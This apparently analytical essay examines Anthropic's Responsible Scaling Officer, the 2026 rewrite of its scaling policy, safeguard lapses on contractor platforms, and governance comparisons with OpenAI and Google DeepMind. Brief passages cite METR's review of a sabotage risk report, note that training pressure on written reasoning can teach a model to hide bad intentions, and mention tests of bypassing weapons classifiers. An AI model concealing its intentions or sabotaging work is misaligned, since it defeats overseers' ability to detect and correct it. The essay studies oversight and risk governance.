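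The Next Web mentions no finding that the gap broke the RSP, but on the facts it reports, the gap looks like a breach of version 2.2, which was in force until February 2026. Since version 2.0, the ASL-3 standard had allowed lighter safeguards for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, but it still required access controls and monitoring. The vendors' checks might count as weak access control, but the missing monitoring is harder to excuse. Anthropic had also said in its non-binding plans of October 2024 that it would carefully vet outside partners before relaxing safeguards for them.

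The case is less clear for the last two months of the gap, when version 3 applied. Under version 3.4, if Anthropic departs from the safeguards described in a Risk Report, it can still comply with the policy by tracking the departure and reporting it, generally in the next Risk Report. If version 3.0 had the same wording, the August disclosure may have been what the policy required. In that case, a serious safeguard failure might not count as noncompliance, provided Anthropic noticed and disclosed it.

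An outside tip in April 2026 revealed a second incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors obtained no model weights or customer data.

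Mowshowitz considered the August disclosures a moderately positive sign, provided Anthropic was not leaving out the worst mistakes. He had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can compare successive versions of the RSP and read most of the internal reporting policy, but they generally cannot see how many reports staff have made, how the officer resolved them, or what Anthropic told the Board.

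METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains the closest thing to a public count of noncompliance reports. METR asked whether there had been any whistleblowing about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance related to sabotage risks or mitigations. The reply covers only one subject, and METR was relying on the company's word. The absence of reports could mean that there was nothing to report, that staff raised problems informally, or that they did not trust the channel. METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that claims to have found none would be more convincing.

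METR's questions also exposed an error unrelated to a staff report. Anthropic had told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide signs of bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its risk report.

The main assessment by a whistleblower organisation is *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). It covers the December version of the policy, before the February revision. AIWI welcomed the publication and noted that OpenAI was the only other major AI company to have published its policy. It said Anthropic was the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal, although AIWI itself had been campaigning for publication since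 July.

AIWI called the policy partial because it covers only breaches of the RSP, while other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. It was also unsure of the legal basis for Anthropic's statement that the law protects employees who raise RSP concerns internally. Legal protection matters because people who report internally do face retaliation. AIWI cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that in 95% of documented retaliation cases, the person had first reported internally. That figure is less striking given that 75% of people in successful cases in 2021 had also reported internally first.

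AIWI did not assess how well the system protects people. It promised a fuller evaluation and asked for regular data, such as the number of reports, the share made anonymously and the rate of retaliation. Anthropic had committed in the December policy to monitor compliance through internal and external reviews, but it does not appear to have published such figures.

Since October 2024, Anthropic has also promised in the RSP to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. By now it should have commissioned about two. No results appear to be public, and the company's page of policy updates contained none when Anthropic revised it in May 2026. The reviews may still have happened, because Anthropic never explicitly promised to publish them.

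## The 2026 policy rewrite and the dispute over independence

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the RSP with version 3.0 and dropped the policy's best-known commitment, to halt development or release unilaterally if safeguards were inadequate. The rewrite is a good test of the officer's independence because the officer would have had to help enforce that commitment and is also one of the two people who propose changes to the policy.

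### What Anthropic gave up and what it added

Anthropic had described the earlier RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". But as GovAI points out, even version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Version 2.0 broadened this into the exception for competitors with weaker safeguards.

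The rewrite mainly lowered the safeguards Anthropic starts from. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if competitors did not match them. It now starts with essentially its existing ASL-3 protections and will go further if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also removed a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Under version 2.2, if a model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

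Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on 6 October, almost three months early, the company used an automated system to meet its goal of matching outside testers at bypassing its weapons classifiers. The Roadmap's goals can evidently lead to completed work, but Anthropic itself set this goal, ran the comparison and declared the goal met.

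### Who rewrote the policy

Kaplan, who as far as is known was still the officer, defended the rewrite in an interview with TIME. He said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeated the remark the next day, attributing it only to an executive.

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay he published on the day of the change, he wrote that he had pushed for it for about a year and took significant responsibility for it. He added that he had advised on the RSP while reporting to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

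The person who led the rewrite had worked under Kaplan, who defended the result in public. Kaplan presumably supported the change and had some say in its content, since the policy required that he propose it. There appears to be no public record of whether he altered the drafts, had doubts or disagreed with Amodei, or of what the LTBT said when the Board consulted it.

Karnofsky's first argument was that some of the old requirements were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and the company would then have needed protection against state-backed attackers. He thought it could achieve that protection in that time only by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. He did not want Anthropic to do either while competitors carried on.

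He also described a "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that a risk is low nor convince others that it is high. Anthropic entered this zone when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025. More than nine months later, despite work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky feared that a company that paused then would seem to be raising a false alarm, and would mostly help its rivals to raise money and recruit.

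His third argument, the most relevant to the officer, was that there was enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because a different answer could have forced a very damaging pause. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself. His account is unusually direct evidence from inside the company, and it supports both sides of the dispute. The officer has less reason to avoid an honest finding of dangerous abilities if it no longer triggers a pause. But an officer who wants to stop a model can no longer point to a written rule that requires it, and has to persuade the CEO on the merits.

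Some of the pressure remains, because declaring that the threshold for automated research has been met still has consequences for Anthropic's reputation and for outside review.

Much of the anger about version 3.0 concerned trust. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter on his essay replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the original commitments. Kaplan was there as a co-founder, so the complaint that Anthropic broke its word applies more directly to him.

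The argument resumed in October, when the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the rewrite in a list of nine criticisms of Anthropic. In a long reply, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine matters better but defended the RSP changes as necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed its next model at its own discretion, nine months after dropping the pause commitment. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The delay supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can slow down without a rule requiring it to. Without such a rule, however,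 another delay would depend on the same few people reaching the same conclusion again.

### The officer's conflicts of interest

The officer proposes the rules, interprets them and approves models under them. Each power would be normal for a senior executive, but when one person holds all three, that person's mistaken or self-serving view can determine the outcome at every stage, except where the Board is involved. Kaplan is also Chief Science Officer, which adds to the problem because he has a professional interest in the success of the research whose products he assesses, and he may have approved the approach that created the risk.

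The external reviewers of a Risk Report must have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the company has set no such rule for the officer, and a co-founder could hardly meet one. Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 put a market price on the founders' holdings, so news of a delayed model could now reduce the value of the officer's shares the same day. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That reduces the personal gain from an unsafe release, though a founder may care just as much about the company's success or the causes the money would support.

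In explaining the rules for reviewers, Karnofsky said he wanted people without any connection that could create a conflict of interest "in reality or perception". He worried even about non-profit organisations that might hope for donations from Anthropic's staff. The officer falls far short of that standard. But a reviewer and an officer do different jobs, and nobody expects a company's head of compliance to have no stake in it. The contrast is a problem only if outsiders treat the officer's approval as independent assurance, and Anthropic does not appear to have described it that way.

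Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Kaplan are also three of the seven co-founders who jointly hold a narrow majority of ordinary votes. This probably protects the officer from investors who want faster releases, but it also means that outside shareholders could not force the company to appoint someone more independent. Only the LTBT, through the directors it elects, has a realistic chance of doing so.

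Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who is the CEO's sister and chairs the Board that had to approve the rewrite. There is no evidence that these family ties affected the outcome, and the merits of the arguments for version 3.0 don't depend on who made them. But the ties meant that independent judgment of the proposal had to come mainly from the LTBT and the directors it had chosen.

The complaint that too much depends on individuals predates version 3.0. In October 2024, the online commenter aysja objected that Anthropic's response to dangerous abilities now depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan" rather than on fixed evaluations. Another reader replied that version 1.0 had not fully specified its evaluations either. The reader also noted that the two executives would decide only after staff had argued that a model was below a threshold, which gave them something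 closer to a veto than a power to approve models without scrutiny.

The commenter accepted both points and retracted part of the criticism, but still thought the policy had become weaker. Version 1.0 had at least tied its response to measurable results, such as a model passing half of the autonomy tasks. That narrower objection is well founded, and it applies even more to version 3.0. In the second of his two essays, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument about risk but also decides which arguments count as good.

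### Arguments for a senior insider

A co-founder can get other executives to act, which may matter more than independence in day-to-day work. Karnofsky's account of the ASL-3 safeguards somewhat supports this. To make Claude hard to misuse for weapons, staff had to build classifiers into the production systems, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, rule on exemption requests, and get partner companies to run the same filters. These tasks belonged to teams with different managers and priorities. The officer was involved in many of the decisions and met regularly with people from the various departments.

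Karnofsky credited the RSP and did not mention the officer's seniority, so using his account to argue for a founder in the post requires an inference. The inference is plausible, because a mid-level compliance manager would probably struggle to get a busy product team to accept extra work. But the biological classifiers were off on the contractor platforms for almost a year even with a senior officer in the post.

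The officer's shares could even make a decision to stop a launch more credible, because a warning is more convincing when the person giving it stands to lose a lot of money. But owning shares gives no reason to expect the officer to make that decision.

There is also a general argument, which Anthropic does not appear to have made about the officer, that independence belongs with the Board and the LTBT. They can replace an executive who approves unsafe models, so the officer need not be neutral. But both bodies depend on the officer and the CEO for much of their information, and the rewrite does not settle whether they provide a strong check. The Board approved the rewrite, but the directors may have deferred to management or found the case persuasive.

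Publishing Risk Reports may be the better protection. Karnofsky argued that a policy's text cannot force a company to assess risks well, but that outsiders can compare different companies' reports and press the weaker ones to improve. GovAI also considered the reports a meaningful step, particularly because they cover internal models and give Anthropic's reasons for proceeding. It knew of no other frontier company that did this in a structured way. But it warned that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework" in most cases, since it sets its goals, judges its progress and chooses what to redact.

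Since then, Anthropic has started to let outsiders see more. In his autumn essays, Amodei called for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. He said Anthropic had voluntarily committed to this and had begun working with some. These evaluators could notice a bad decision before it appears in a report, which would partly make up for the officer's lack of independence. However, they could not overrule the officer, and their value depends on what Anthropic allows them to publish.

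Amodei's own defence, in his October reply to Calvin, was the company's record. He said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced the company to make several of them. The record is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes put safety before revenue, but it is weaker evidence about the officer, because no public account separates Kaplan's judgment from Amodei's.

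### Outside assessments

Few outsiders have assessed the officer's role directly, but GovAI's suggestions for version 3.0 come close. In them, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund proposed that Anthropic require Board approval to deploy any model above a certain level of ability, and that it commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. The first proposal would take the final decision on the most dangerous models away from the CEO and the officer. The second would give the officer a firmer claim to resources. Neither would burden Anthropic much or require it to pause on its own.

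Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise they did not expect it to keep. They still worried that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar frameworks by then, would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

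The published ratings assess companies more broadly, and most predate version 3.0. In its AI Safety Index of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ overall, the highest grade of any company, and an A− for governance and accountability. That category covered company structure, lobbying and whistleblowing, so the grade is weak evidence of whether the person who approves models is independent. Anthropic received another C+ overall in December 2025.

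SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, was more critical. In October 2024 it lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 because version 2.0 had replaced precise thresholds with vaguer descriptions. In July 2025, using a new method, it gave Anthropic 35%, ahead of OpenAI on 33% and Google DeepMind on 20%. Its criteria included risk governance and how companies identify, analyse and treat risks. Anthropic led both organisations' rankings, but neither considered its performance adequate.

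The "three lines of defence" model from corporate risk management offers a more specific test. Jonas Schuett, a governance researcher, has applied it to AI companies. The first line is the teams that build the product and manage its risks. The second is the risk and compliance staff who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board independently of management.

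On this model, Kaplan seems to belong to the first line as Chief Science Officer and to the second as Responsible Scaling Officer, so he would sometimes have to challenge his own research organisation. The closest thing to a third line in the RSP is the yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures, which could catch a skipped step but not necessarily a poor judgment about risk. A full-time officer with no research post would fit the model better, and Anthropic could make that change without rewriting the policy.

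A much larger dispute concerns the company as a whole. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement by scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders on 18 November, shortly before the share sale. The signatories object that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself yet "races to build it first". Making the officer more independent would not address this objection, because the officer's job is to carry out a policy that assumes Anthropic will keep building frontier models. Someone could also support Anthropic's strategy and still think that Kaplan holds too many roles.

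### Who decides at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Under the Preparedness Framework it published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and makes recommendations, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. The board's safety committee oversees the process. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee had recently become independent of management, and the computer scientist Zico Kolter chaired it.

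Google DeepMind relies on committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework assigned approval of plans for dangerous abilities to corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. As at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, executives make the decisions at Anthropic, but Anthropic is more unusual in naming one officer who shares responsibility with the CEO. That makes it easier to know whom to hold to account than at Google DeepMind, where responsibility is spread across a council. But outside the exception for marginal risk analysis, Anthropic's RSP has no equivalent to OpenAI's board committee, which has a stated power to delay a release.
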